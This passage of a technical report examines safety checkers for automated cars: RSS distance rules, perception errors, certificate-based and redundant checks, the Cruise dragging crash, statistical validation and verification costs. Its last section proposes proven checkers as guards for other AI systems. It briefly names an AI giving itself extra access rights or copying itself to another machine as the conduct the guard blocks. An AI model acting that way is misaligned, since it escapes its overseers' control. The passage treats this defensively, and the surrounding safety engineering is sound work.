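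A manufacturer that sets its own values therefore has an incentive to choose a low B, which shortens the gap and shifts responsibility to others. Regulators could make the assumption true by limiting how hard cars may brake, but Koopman and colleagues warn that a strict limit would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes. Intel also doubts that such a limit would be acceptable.

Standards bodies have begun to address the problem. According to Mobileye, China's ITS Industry Alliance approved a standard, 0116-2019, that uses RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response. Mobileye also lists IEEE 2846, a standard on safety in automated vehicles' decisions that companies across the industry could help write. Hasuo writes that people advocate using RSS in standards efforts, and names IEEE 2846 in particular.

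In Arizona, the Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM) set out to choose representative values from existing US driving data. IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* names Mobileye as a member and RSS as an influence on the project. Mobileye has useful expertise but also a commercial interest in the result. Public data and methods would let others check the values.

United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, instead compares the automated car with a model of a careful and competent human driver. If the model driver would have avoided a collision, the automated car should have avoided it too.

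How much the rules restrict driving depends on the driver model they use. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver to cause collisions with an automated car in city traffic. They then asked whether each of three reference drivers would have avoided those collisions. The reference drivers differ mainly in how quickly they react and how they brake.

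| Reference driver | Collisions it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| Model from UN Regulation 157 | 88.7% |
| Japanese careful-driver model | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |

All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8 percent of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2 percent. For the remaining 24 percent, whether the automated car failed depends on which reference driver is used. The high figure for RSS suggests that an RSS checker could have prevented most of these crashes. But it doesn't measure how well a checker would work, because Xiao and colleagues trained the simulated driver to cause avoidable collisions and never ran the planner with a checker attached. At roundabouts, where braking alone is less often enough, each reference driver avoided a smaller share of collisions, and the UN model's share fell to 57.5 percent.

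Companies were using RSS on the road before regulators had settled these questions. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye's test fleet of fully automated vehicles already used it. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019) proposed extending it to all modern cars, including those with human drivers, at what they described as a mild cost. The choice of response time would matter even more for human drivers. With the other example values unchanged, a person who takes 2 seconds to react needs 120 metres at 90 km/h. A checker that enforced that distance would flag most drivers, but one that intervened only when it had to brake could use its own response time of 0.3 seconds and let them drive much as they do now.

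## What happens when the checker is given a wrong picture of the road?

A checker that receives a wrong state estimate can apply its rule correctly and still approve an action that causes a crash. Some perception errors only make the car too cautious. A larger safety margin can compensate for others, but no margin protects against an obstacle that perception never reports.

### Sorting the errors

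*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) summarises a test for sorting perception errors. The test compares the actions the safety rule allows in the reported state with those it allows in the true state. An error is a potential risk only if it makes the rule allow an action that it would forbid in the true state.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second, and perception reports that the car in front is doing the same. With Hasuo's example values, the checker requires a gap of 50.4 metres. If the front car is really doing 24 metres per second, it can stop in 36 metres instead of 39.1, so the gap should be 3.1 metres larger. If perception reports 24 metres per second when the front car is really doing 25, the required gap is 3.1 metres larger than necessary, which wastes road space but is safe.

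The table applies the same values to other errors.

| Error | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|
| Perception reports the gap as 2 m longer than it is | 2 m |
| It reports the front car as 1 m/s faster than it is | 3.1 m |
| It reports the ego vehicle as 1 m/s slower than it is | 6.8 m |
| It reports the front car's braking 0.1 seconds late | 3.9 m |
| It reports a stationary object as a car moving at 25 m/s | 39.1 m |
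| It never reports the object | No distance is enough |
| It puts the front car in the wrong lane | No distance is enough |
| It reports an object that isn't there | None, but the car may brake for nothing |

To allow for the first three errors together, a designer has to add about 12 metres to the safe distance, for a total of 62 metres. Mistaking a stationary object for a moving car causes a much larger error, because the checker then subtracts a braking distance for an object that isn't moving. Other mistakes about an object's type matter less. If perception labels a standing pedestrian as a post, the checker leaves out the half metre that RSS allows for a person who starts to walk.

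Errors about lanes can make the checker misplace other cars, because RSS measures positions relative to the lane. Suppose the road bends with a radius of 350 metres, but the state estimate shows it as straight. A car 50 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's lane is then about 3.6 metres to one side of the lane's estimated position. The checker places the car in the next lane and lets the ego vehicle accelerate towards it.

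Detecting an object that isn't there makes the car less useful and can also cause a crash. If the car brakes hard when the motorway ahead is clear, a driver following too closely may hit it.

Missed objects have the worst safety record of any perception error. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a survey of all fatal collisions involving driving automation found a confirmed or suspected failure to detect an obstacle in every one. The missed obstacle may be in plain view, unlike the hidden road users that RSS has separate rules for.

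### Rules for an uncertain picture

*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020), short for perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS, extends RSS to uncertain state estimates. Czarnecki explains in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* that perception supplies a range of speeds instead of a single speed, and a broad object category when the precise type is uncertain. Together these describe a set of credible states, and the checker allows an action only if it would be safe in all of them.

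In Czarnecki's example, an object in the lane ahead could be a moving vehicle or a stationary obstruction. Suppose it is 70 metres away and the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second. If the perception system establishes that the object is a vehicle travelling at 24.5 to 25.5 metres per second, the safe distance is about 52 metres and the ego vehicle may follow it. If the object might be stationary, the safe distance is 89.5 metres and the ego vehicle must brake. Braking is safe in both cases, so the checker requires it until the perception system rules out a stationary object.

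Developers can also use the method to find where accuracy matters most. In Czarnecki's example, perception must always determine whether anything obstructs the lane, and how far away it is to within 5 centimetres, at a risk level of one in a billion. It needs to tell a vehicle from a stationary obstruction only 90 percent of the time, at a risk level of one in ten thousand, because the car can brake when the classification is uncertain.

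These targets are demanding. While *PURSS* was still under review, Czarnecki concluded that nobody could assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires. He thought machine learning was more useful for reducing risk further ahead.

A designer must also decide how wide the set of credible states should be. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) limits the probability that the safe distance based on the true state is larger than the one the ego vehicle applies. For example, suppose errors in the front car's estimated speed follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. The ego vehicle then needs 4.7 extra metres to keep that probability at one in a thousand, and 8.8 to keep it at one in a billion. The second figure is less than twice the first, but it relies on the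 bell curve being right for errors so rare that hardly anyone has observed them.

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that takes a controller that is safe when its sensors are perfect and automatically repairs it to handle uncertain perception. The example is a heater that must keep a swimming pool between 30°C and 40°C. The controller heats the water if it is too cold, cools it if it is too hot, and otherwise keeps it within the range.

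The first step adds the sensor error to the model, which now tracks both the true temperature and the measured one. With an error of up to 3 degrees, the controller is no longer safe. If the sensor reads 29°C when the water is at 32°C, the controller may heat it by 11 degrees, to 43°C.

Kobayashi and colleagues then try two repairs. The more conservative one permits only changes that every relevant part of the original controller permits. If the reading is 29°C, the water could be anywhere from 26°C to 32°C. The rule for cold water permits heating by 4 to 10 degrees, and the rule for water already in range permits 0 to 8. The repaired controller therefore heats by 4 to 8 degrees, which is safe whatever the true temperature.

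The other repair permits any available action that is safe for every possible true temperature, even if the original controller would have used it only in a different situation. The two repairs tolerate different sensor errors in an energy-saving version of the heater, which may change the temperature by at most 4 degrees when the water is already in range. If the sensor error is up to e degrees either way, water that might be at 30°C might also be 2e degrees colder and need that much heating. The conservative repair must stay within the 4-degree limit, so it works only if e is at most 2. The other repair drops the limit and works up to an error of 5 degrees, when the possible temperatures span the whole 10-degree safe range.

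This is useful for choosing a sensor, because the designer can see how much accuracy is worth paying for. But the proof assumes that the true state is always within the stated error of the measured one. Kobayashi and colleagues can state such a limit for a thermometer, but it is much harder to state one for a neural network that detects pedestrians, since it may report an empty road when a person is standing in it. *The missing link* (2021) proposes working out which patterns of misperception are hazardous and then gathering evidence, which has to come from outside the checker, that the perception component avoids them.

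### Certified Control

Another approach is to let the checker test perception's conclusions against raw sensor data. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) first considered giving the checker a simple perception system of its own, but decided that it couldn't be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to catch real dangers and tolerant enough to avoid false alarms all at once. For example, a checker might use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. If it brakes only when 10 percent of the beams hit something nearby, it could miss a motorcycle. With a much lower threshold it would brake for snowflakes, and software that can tell snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

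In Certified Control, the main software must give the checker a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains selected sensor readings and, where necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose which ones to include but can't alter them. Checking a certificate is easier than producing one, just as in Sha's sorting example, where checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

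The lidar certificate has to show that the lane ahead is clear. A beam that returns from 100 metres away must have had an unobstructed path for 100 metres. The checker therefore makes three tests:

- Every reading in the certificate comes from at least the stopping distance away.
- The readings reach from one side of the lane to the other and from bottom to top.
- No gap between neighbouring readings is larger than a set limit.

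If an obstacle inside the stopping distance were wider and taller than the permitted gaps, at least one beam would have hit it and returned a shorter distance. The certificate would then fail the first test. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checker's code performs these tests, and used an automatic prover to check the geometric argument for rows of up to 99 readings.

Researchers tried the checker on a one-tenth-scale car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, the main software left out the confetti readings, and the checker correctly accepted what remained. They then altered the main software to also discard readings from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left gaps in the certificate, and the checker rejected it.

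The checker took 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificates took 2,162. Two general-purpose libraries account for most of those 2,162 lines, and only 98 were written for the task. But the main software in this test did little more than filter snow, so the difference would be much greater in a real car with neural networks.

The size of the gaps permitted between lidar readings limits the guarantee. An earlier version, described in *Certified Control* by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, used a setting that could miss obstacles up to 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that distance, the checker could rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. More readings would improve horizontal resolution but not vertical resolution, because the lidar scans in only 16 rows. A horizontal barrier at a car park could fall between two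 of them. The checker also can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

A more basic restriction is that this certificate treats every object as stationary. At 25 metres per second, the ego vehicle needs 89.5 metres to stop, so the checker would reject the certificate if a car were 60 metres ahead, even one moving at the same speed. RSS would allow that gap. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to certificates, but the certificate would then also need evidence of the other car's speed.

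### Checking lane lines

A second type of certificate uses a camera image to support the main software's claim about where the lane lines are. The checker first tests whether the proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart. It then uses conventional image processing to test whether they match markings in the image.

Jackson and colleagues ran this checker on recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several cases where openpilot had misplaced the lane lines, although each time openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds. The checker also rejected lines that were hard to see because the paint had faded or cars waiting at a traffic light covered them. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a car. Nobody had yet verified the code.

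Another test simulated main software that reported nonexistent lane lines, altered images or timestamps, reused old images, or sent nothing. The checker detected all four. It commanded a stop if it received no certificate for 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels 20 metres.

Lane lines can match the camera image and still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe a Tesla that nearly drove into a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a band of sunlight on the barrier for a lane line. Their checker rejected the lines in that image, but a similar reflection could pass both tests, so they added lidar readings to show that the lines lie on the ground. They then arranged two strips of tape to look like a lane to the camera, with one strip raised on a platform, and the combined checker rejected the pair.

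The combined checker relied on the main software's estimate of where the ground was, which was unreliable on steep or uneven roads. *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020) therefore adds a certificate for the ground itself. Any interpretation that a certificate relies on also needs evidence, and the checker grows each time such evidence is added. The lane-line checker already had 325 lines of code, ten times as many as the obstacle checker.

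### A separate obstacle detector

Synergistic Redundancy gives the safety software a simple perception system of its own. Its detector uses lidar to determine whether an obstacle exists and where it is, but doesn't identify it. Bansal and colleagues ran the detector alongside Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. If the detector finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed and the car could hit it, the safety software brakes.

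The detector uses geometry instead of a neural network, which allowed Bansal and colleagues to work out when it is certain to succeed. With the lidar in their simulation, it always detects an obstacle of height y metres at a distance of x metres if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034.

If the back of a saloon car is taken to be 0.75 metres high, the detector is certain to find it within 21.2 metres. A car travelling at 17.71 metres per second (about 64 km/h) can stop within that distance, assuming a safety margin of 10 centimetres, braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the guarantee covers only obstacles taller than about 1.5 metres, so it doesn't apply to most saloon cars or many children.

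The assumed delay is too short. In the same tests, the detector and the software that responds to it took about 8 milliseconds on average, but their worst times add up to 48 milliseconds. Allowing for those worst times would lower the safe speed only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second.

Bansal and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle from ten distances and at eight speeds, running each combination ten times. In one set of runs, they made the safety software treat the obstacle as one that Apollo had missed. At speeds below the limit, the car did as well as one that braked from the start of the run. This supports the calculation, although only three of the tested speeds were below the limit (5, 10 and 15 metres per second). At higher speeds the car sometimes stopped in time, but this was not guaranteed.

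The design protects against missed obstacles but not against bad planning. If Apollo detects an obstacle and hits it anyway, the safety software doesn't intervene. Bansal and colleagues defend this with the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and their safety software can't determine which is worse. An RSS checker could catch some of these planning errors, so the two methods complement each other.

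Bad weather reduces the guarantee further. As a cautious rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues cut the maximum speed to about a third of its clear-air value in haze and a tenth in dense fog. A car limited to 64 km/h in clear air would be limited to about 6 km/h in dense fog.

### The Cruise collision

A wrong picture of the road can also make the fallback dangerous. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi struck her, then dragged her underneath it during a further manoeuvre. She survived with severe injuries.

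*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) examines the collision using an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi was manoeuvring to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a safe state in which a vehicle can remain after a fault or crash. The manoeuvre was meant to improve safety, but the taxi hadn't detected the pedestrian underneath it.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes several errors that led up to this. The software failed to recognise that the other vehicle was about to hit the pedestrian, and lost track of her after it did. When the taxi began to move again, the software no longer took into account that the taxi had just run over what was presumably a pedestrian. Her legs were partly in view of one of the taxi's cameras.

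A checker that shared this state estimate would have had no basis for rejecting the manoeuvre. RSS forbids a stopped car from setting off in a dangerous situation, but that rule can't protect a person the perception system has lost track of. The detector in Synergistic Redundancy might not have helped either, because for one typical lidar its guarantee begins 6.7 metres from the car, and other sensors have to cover the space closer in.

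Pulling over is often a better fallback than stopping in a traffic lane, but after a collision with a person, staying still is much safer. The choice of fallback should therefore depend on how reliable the car's picture of the road is. An impact that doesn't match the perception data, or a pedestrian who disappears from it at close range, is strong evidence that the picture is wrong. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* notes that the taxi could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. The remote assistance team seems to have known about the dragging almost immediately.

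### Shared or separate perception

A checker that uses the planner's perception gets the most detailed picture available, including the speeds and types of other road users. This detail lets it permit normal driving, but the checker also misses anything the planner's perception misses.

Separate perception can catch what the main system misses, but only if the two fail in different circumstances. Neither Synergistic Redundancy nor the lidar certificate relies on neural networks to find obstacles, but both rely on the lidar. Thick fog or a faulty sensor could affect both the main software and the check, much as one electrical fault at Osan disabled an F-16's checker and misled its pilot. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a checker could have its own additional sensor, which would help if another sensor failed but not necessarily in fog.

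The argument that a checker with its own perception can't be verifiable, sensitive and tolerant all at once is persuasive for the whole driving task. To apply all of RSS, the checker's perception would need to recognise lanes, traffic lights and right of way, and estimate every road user's speed, which would make it about as hard to verify as the system it checks. Synergistic Redundancy shows that the argument is weaker for a single narrow question. A small detector can establish whether something tall enough is in the way, if the car drives slowly enough and passengers accept some unnecessary braking.

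A sensible design would therefore use both. A separate check could guard against missed obstacles, the most dangerous omission, while the RSS checker would still rely on the main perception system for everything else, including speeds, lanes and priority, with margins for that system's errors. Those margins would be only as good as the evidence for the error limits behind them. On a motorway, the obstacle check would also need a longer-range guarantee than Bansal and colleagues have established.

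## Does separating action checks from perception make verification tractable?

Any margin for perception errors depends on evidence about how often perception is wrong. When fatal errors are rare, collecting that evidence takes an enormous amount of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS partly to avoid this. They argue that once a formal rule governs the car's actions, developers can prove mathematically that those actions are safe and test perception on recorded data.

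### Why test drives aren't enough

Their target is one fatal accident per billion hours. A lemma in the paper shows why even a clean record over that time would be weak evidence. Suppose the car has an accident in any given hour with probability p, where p is below 0.1, and the hours are independent of one another. The probability that it gets through 1/p hours without an accident is

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e^(−2) ≈ 0.14.

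The proof substitutes x = p into the inequality 1 − x ≥ e^(−2x), which holds for x between 0 and 0.1, and raises both sides to the power 1/p. For small p, the true probability is about 0.37.

Suppose a car causes a fatal accident every 100 million hours on average, ten times the acceptable rate. It has a 37 percent chance of driving 100 million hours without one. If that happens, its test results will be the same as those of a perfect car driven for the same time, so any fixed method of judging the results, however good the statistics, must give both cars the same verdict.

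The lemma gives only the minimum amount of driving needed. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate how much would be enough. About 3/p hours of accident-free driving give 95 percent confidence that the accident rate is below p per hour. For the RSS target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340 years for a thousand test cars driving day and night.

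Most changes to the planning software are harmless, but the count restarts after each one because showing that a change is harmless requires understanding how the planner works, which is very hard with a large learned planner. Testers could instead count something more common than fatal accidents, such as takeovers by a safety driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that easy roads produce few takeovers, and that near misses may not predict the rare, difficult cases in which people die.

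Simulating billions of miles may be cheaper than driving them, but engineers must show that the simulator is accurate. Suppose they run one planner in the simulator and on the road, and the accident rates differ by at most one per billion hours. They then install a new planner that makes an odd move once in 100 million hours, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers don't react to odd moves as people do, the simulator will miss a fault that occurs at ten times the permitted rate. Engineers would therefore have to validate the simulator again for every planner. They might avoid this by, for instance, studying how people react to strange driving, but they would need to know those reactions extremely well.

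### What a checker changes

With a checker, the safety proof does not depend on the planner, so verification need not start over when the planner changes. In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machines), Fulton and Platzer apply this to a planner that is still learning. They prove a simple controller safe in KeYmaera X, the tool that Strauss and Mitsch used for RSS, and derive two monitors from the proof. The control monitor tests whether a proposed action obeys the proved rule, and the model monitor tests whether the car's latest movement matches the equations of motion. As long as the model monitor finds no discrepancy, the planner may choose only actions that the control monitor allows. The car then stays safe whatever the planner learns, provided the equations are accurate.

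Perception still needs testing, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can do this offline, on recordings whose true contents are known. Developers can reuse the same recordings for each new version of the software, because perception only has to describe what they contain. They can't test a planner this way, because a recording can't show how other road users would have reacted to the planner's actions.

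Offline testing needs a definition of failure. The paper defines a safety-critical miss as an error that makes a dangerous situation look safe, and a safety-critical ghost as one that makes a safe situation look dangerous. Such errors can look small by ordinary measures of accuracy. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped car 150 metres ahead. It must brake at 3 m/s² if the car is in its lane, but needn't brake hard if the car is at the roadside. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, so confusing them is an error of about 3 percent of the distance.

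Without further assumptions, testing perception offline would still require more than a billion hours of recordings, as many hours as 3.3 million Americans spend driving in a year. People must also label the recordings. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test of perception to German safety standards would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. The labelling would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

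Developers fix the failures they find in recordings, so when they reuse the same recordings over many updates, the software may do better on them than on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to testing cars on a fixed list of scenarios.

### From a billion hours to 100,000

Redundancy reduces the number of hours of driving data needed to validate perception. Three perception systems, each using a different technology, separately classify the situation as safe or dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A safety-critical miss then requires at least two systems to miss the danger at once, and a safety-critical ghost requires at least two to raise a false alarm at once. With only two systems, a car that braked whenever either one reported danger would miss fewer dangers but would brake for false alarms from either system.

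Let p be the probability that a system misses a danger in a given hour. Suppose that any two systems miss together at most c times as often as they would by chance, so that c = 1 if their failures are independent. There are three pairs of systems, so the probability of a miss by the majority is at most

3cp².

If each system fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the majority misses a danger at most three times in 10 billion hours. Each system therefore needs to meet only the 100,000-hour rate. Testing that takes on the order of 100,000 hours of recordings, about as many hours as 330 American drivers drive in a year.

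The arithmetic is right. For 95 percent confidence in all three systems, each would need about 220,000 hours without a miss, which is the same order of magnitude. Gottschalk and colleagues find a similar benefit. In their best case, two independent systems reduce the test data needed by a factor of more than 28,000.

However, the result depends heavily on c. If each system fails once per 100,000 hours, c can be at most 3.3 to meet the RSS target.

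### When two systems fail together

The table shows how often two systems fail together if each fails once in 100,000 hours.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail once in | c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 billion hours | 1 |
| 0.01% | 900 million hours | 11 |
| 1% | 10 million hours | 1,000 |
| 60% | 170,000 hours | 60,000 |

If 1 percent of failures share a cause, the two systems fail together a hundred times as often as the target allows. Improving each system also helps less than it would if they were independent. Making each one ten times more reliable cuts coincidental joint failures by a factor of a hundred, but cuts joint failures with a shared cause by only a factor of ten if their share stays the same.

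The 60 percent row comes from an experiment in which Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs, using different training data, designs and starting values. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60. For rare failures, that would mean that when one network fails, the other also fails about 60 percent of the time. The researchers then trained committees of up to five networks to make different mistakes, which could reduce the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the errors were still far from independent.

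These were toy problems with error rates far higher than would be acceptable in a car, so the 0.60 doesn't apply to real sensors. But the experiment shows that training two networks separately doesn't guarantee they are independent.

Cameras, radar and lidar share fewer sources of error than two networks that process the same image. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that in bad weather a camera may miss objects, while a lidar may report ghosts because particles in the air reflect its beams. Misses and ghosts are counted separately, so bad weather need not cause both sensors to miss objects at once. They add that the car drives slowly when a sensor is impaired, which makes any remaining errors less dangerous. This argument works well for fog, but a common cause can also produce errors in several sensors in clear weather.

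*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar software can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it. In a majority vote between a camera, a radar and a lidar, the radar and lidar would then outvote the camera that had detected the object. The framework concludes that using different kinds of sensor can often reduce such shared causes of failure but can't eliminate them.

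Other faults arise outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before the car combines it, and calibration errors that shift the perceived positions of objects while every sensor still appears healthy.

A car can avoid some of these problems by keeping its perception systems separate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* criticizes the traditional design for merging camera, radar and lidar data into one picture, so that the sensors overlap but aren't independent. It proposes two complete systems, one using only radar and lidar, each good enough to drive with on its own. If radar and lidar both missed a stopped car, that would count as one failure, and the other system could still detect the car.

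The two systems can meet the RSS target only if no more than about 0.01 percent of their failures share a cause. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 failures of one system, none of them shared. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that means 3 billion hours of recordings, as many as a direct test of the combined system would need. Testing the systems separately therefore saves data only if their independence is assumed rather than measured. Engineers can produce failures faster by testing in glare or with misaligned sensors, but only for the common causes they have thought of. Shared failures are also hard to find in recordings, because when both systems miss an object, there is no disagreement between them to reveal the error.

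A less ambitious target of one joint failure in 10 million hours is easier to reach. Two systems would meet it if 1 percent of their failures shared a cause. Even if every joint failure killed someone, the result would be a tenth of the fatality rate the RSS paper gives for human drivers. Demonstrating this would take about 30 million hours of driving, which 100,000 drivers could record in a year, although someone would still have to label the recordings.

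### How the planner affects perception

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that what the sensors detect depends on how the car drives, so recordings of human drivers may not represent what an automated car will encounter. They say recordings made with the car's own planner would seem more suitable, but each new planner would then need new recordings. They argue that any reasonable planner changes the sensor data only slightly, and that simple data augmentation (making altered copies of existing data, for example by shifting or darkening an image) can cover the difference.

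Developers can shift recorded images to match small changes in the car's position, such as when the automated car drives 30 centimetres further to the left than people do. But if it edges further out at junctions than people do, its cameras capture streets that a wall hid from the recording camera, and altering the recorded image can't reveal what was there.

Even rare differences matter at these failure rates. Suppose a planner spends 1 percent of its time in positions that human drivers rarely take, and perception misses a danger once every 100 hours in those positions. That adds one miss per 10,000 hours, which is ten times each system's target rate, and tests on the recordings wouldn't reveal it.

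Perception errors can also lead the car into situations that are rare in recordings of human driving. In a recording, a human driver who sees a stopped lorry slows down, even if the software under test misses it. An automated car that misses the lorry keeps going, and is soon closer to it at higher speed than almost any recorded driver. The recordings therefore provide little evidence about whether perception would detect the lorry in time.

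Data augmentation is a kind of simulation, so the paper's objection to simulators applies to it too. The objection is weaker here, because engineers understand how an image changes with the camera's position much better than how people react to strange driving. But the reply also assumes a reasonable planner, whereas the checker's proof holds for any planner, even a random one. Together, the proof and the recordings support a safety claim only for planners that drive enough like the people in the recordings. After each change of planner, developers would need to compare its typical positions and speeds with those in the recordings. This is far less work than another billion hours, but the safety case still depends partly on the planner.

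### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, and David Manheim, who works on AI safety, disagreed about how much such an argument can prove. Manheim proposed building a safe car in layers. An operating system proven correct would run a checker based on RSS, and engineers would estimate how often the sensors fail, as they do for other hardware. The whole car would then have a provable limit on its risk.

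Dietterich replied that safety engineering has traditionally relied on failure rates for parts such as brakes and landing gear, and that perception is harder to treat this way. A perception system must estimate its own uncertainty so that the car can be cautious. Dietterich considers this a solved problem for random variation in familiar conditions, but not for unfamiliar objects. A network can detect a new object only if it represents the object differently from familiar ones. If it represents an overturned lorry the same way as empty road, no later test can tell them apart. Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that this won't happen, and concludes that safety in an open world can't be proved. He adds that prediction has the same problem, since the car may meet kangaroos, toddlers or people on newly invented vehicles.

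Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but denied that it affects the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents. He compared that goal to proving that a program has no known technical flaws, which is worth doing even though criminals can still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich suggested calling this "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved given a stated list of assumptions, and Manheim adopted the phrase. Dietterich also proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the list.

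The narrower goal answers objections about other people's behaviour but not the one about perception, because a car is responsible under RSS if it hits an obstacle it failed to detect. Manheim's proof therefore holds if the sensors are right, but his limit on the overall risk requires a perception failure rate that includes failures on unfamiliar objects.

Dietterich's argument rules out a proof, but statistical evidence is still possible. Test recordings contain unfamiliar objects too, and people can label them even if the software can't recognise them as new. A large enough set of recordings gives an estimate of how often perception fails for any reason, as long as future roads resemble the recorded ones. The estimate goes out of date as new kinds of vehicle appear, which supports Dietterich's recommendation that companies keep monitoring cars after they go on sale. He warns that budget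 cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threats to this work.

Koopman and colleagues are less confident than Dietterich about ordinary sensor noise. There is always some chance that a series of readings will all be badly wrong. Taking more readings lowers that chance, but reducing it to one in a billion hours may take longer than the car has. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 25 metres while waiting for ten more readings at tenth-of-a-second intervals.

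### The cost of proving the checker's code

Proving a rule on paper doesn't prove that the checker's code follows it. The standard example of code that has been proved correct is seL4, a kernel, which is the core program of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4's 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about 435 lines of code per person-year. At this rate, the 32-line obstacle checker from Certified Control would take about one person-month to verify, and its 325-line lane checker about nine. Small checkers were therefore practical to verify even at seL4's rate, but a checker for all the RSS rules would be longer, and every revision would need more expert work.

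Formal verification has since come to require much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times as many as for seL4.

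Those totals aren't directly comparable, because the new proofs establish less about each program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs show that particular test programs finish without a crash or memory error. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes and rely on a model of the processor and operating system. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification. A driving checker needs both kinds of guarantee, since it must keep running and calculate the right distance.

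The new proofs do have one advantage for this purpose. They cover compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, so such proofs could remove the assumption of exact arithmetic that Strauss and Mitsch had to make.

An AI that writes proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so the AI can try again. People still have to decide what to prove. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first write a formal specification of how the software should behave, and that verified software may still behave unexpectedly in use.

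The RSS formulas already provide most of a specification for the checker, which makes it a good candidate for automated proof. Perception has no equivalent, because nobody knows how to formally define which camera images contain a pedestrian. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps verify the checker much more than it helps verify perception.

### What is tractable now

Separating action checks from perception makes it tractable to verify whether an action is safe, given a description of the road. Researchers can prove the safety rule once for each kind of traffic situation, AI can do much of the work of proving the code correct, and developers can replace the planner without repeating either proof. This is a large gain over retesting the whole car after every change.

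The error rate of perception still has to be estimated statistically. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving perception an explicit contract that states the conditions under which its output should be reliable and requires it to report "unknown" when they don't hold. A checker can then slow the car, but it can't respond to an object that perception misses without reporting "unknown". For those errors, the target of one fatal accident per billion hours still depends on an assumption about common causes that would take about 3 billion hours of recordings to confirm.

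## Can the same design guard AI systems that do not drive?

The induction proof behind a checker doesn't depend on roads or cars. David Manheim, who had defended a layered design for a provably safe car, therefore proposed RSS as a model for guarding other AI systems. An untrusted neural network does the work, and a simple checker that engineers have proved correct restricts what the network can output. In computer security, the checker might stop an AI system from giving itself extra access rights or copying itself to another machine. In biology, it might screen every order for synthetic DNA. Manheim doesn't claim that the checker makes the network good at its job, or that it solves AI safety in general.

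### Too strict, or impossible to prove

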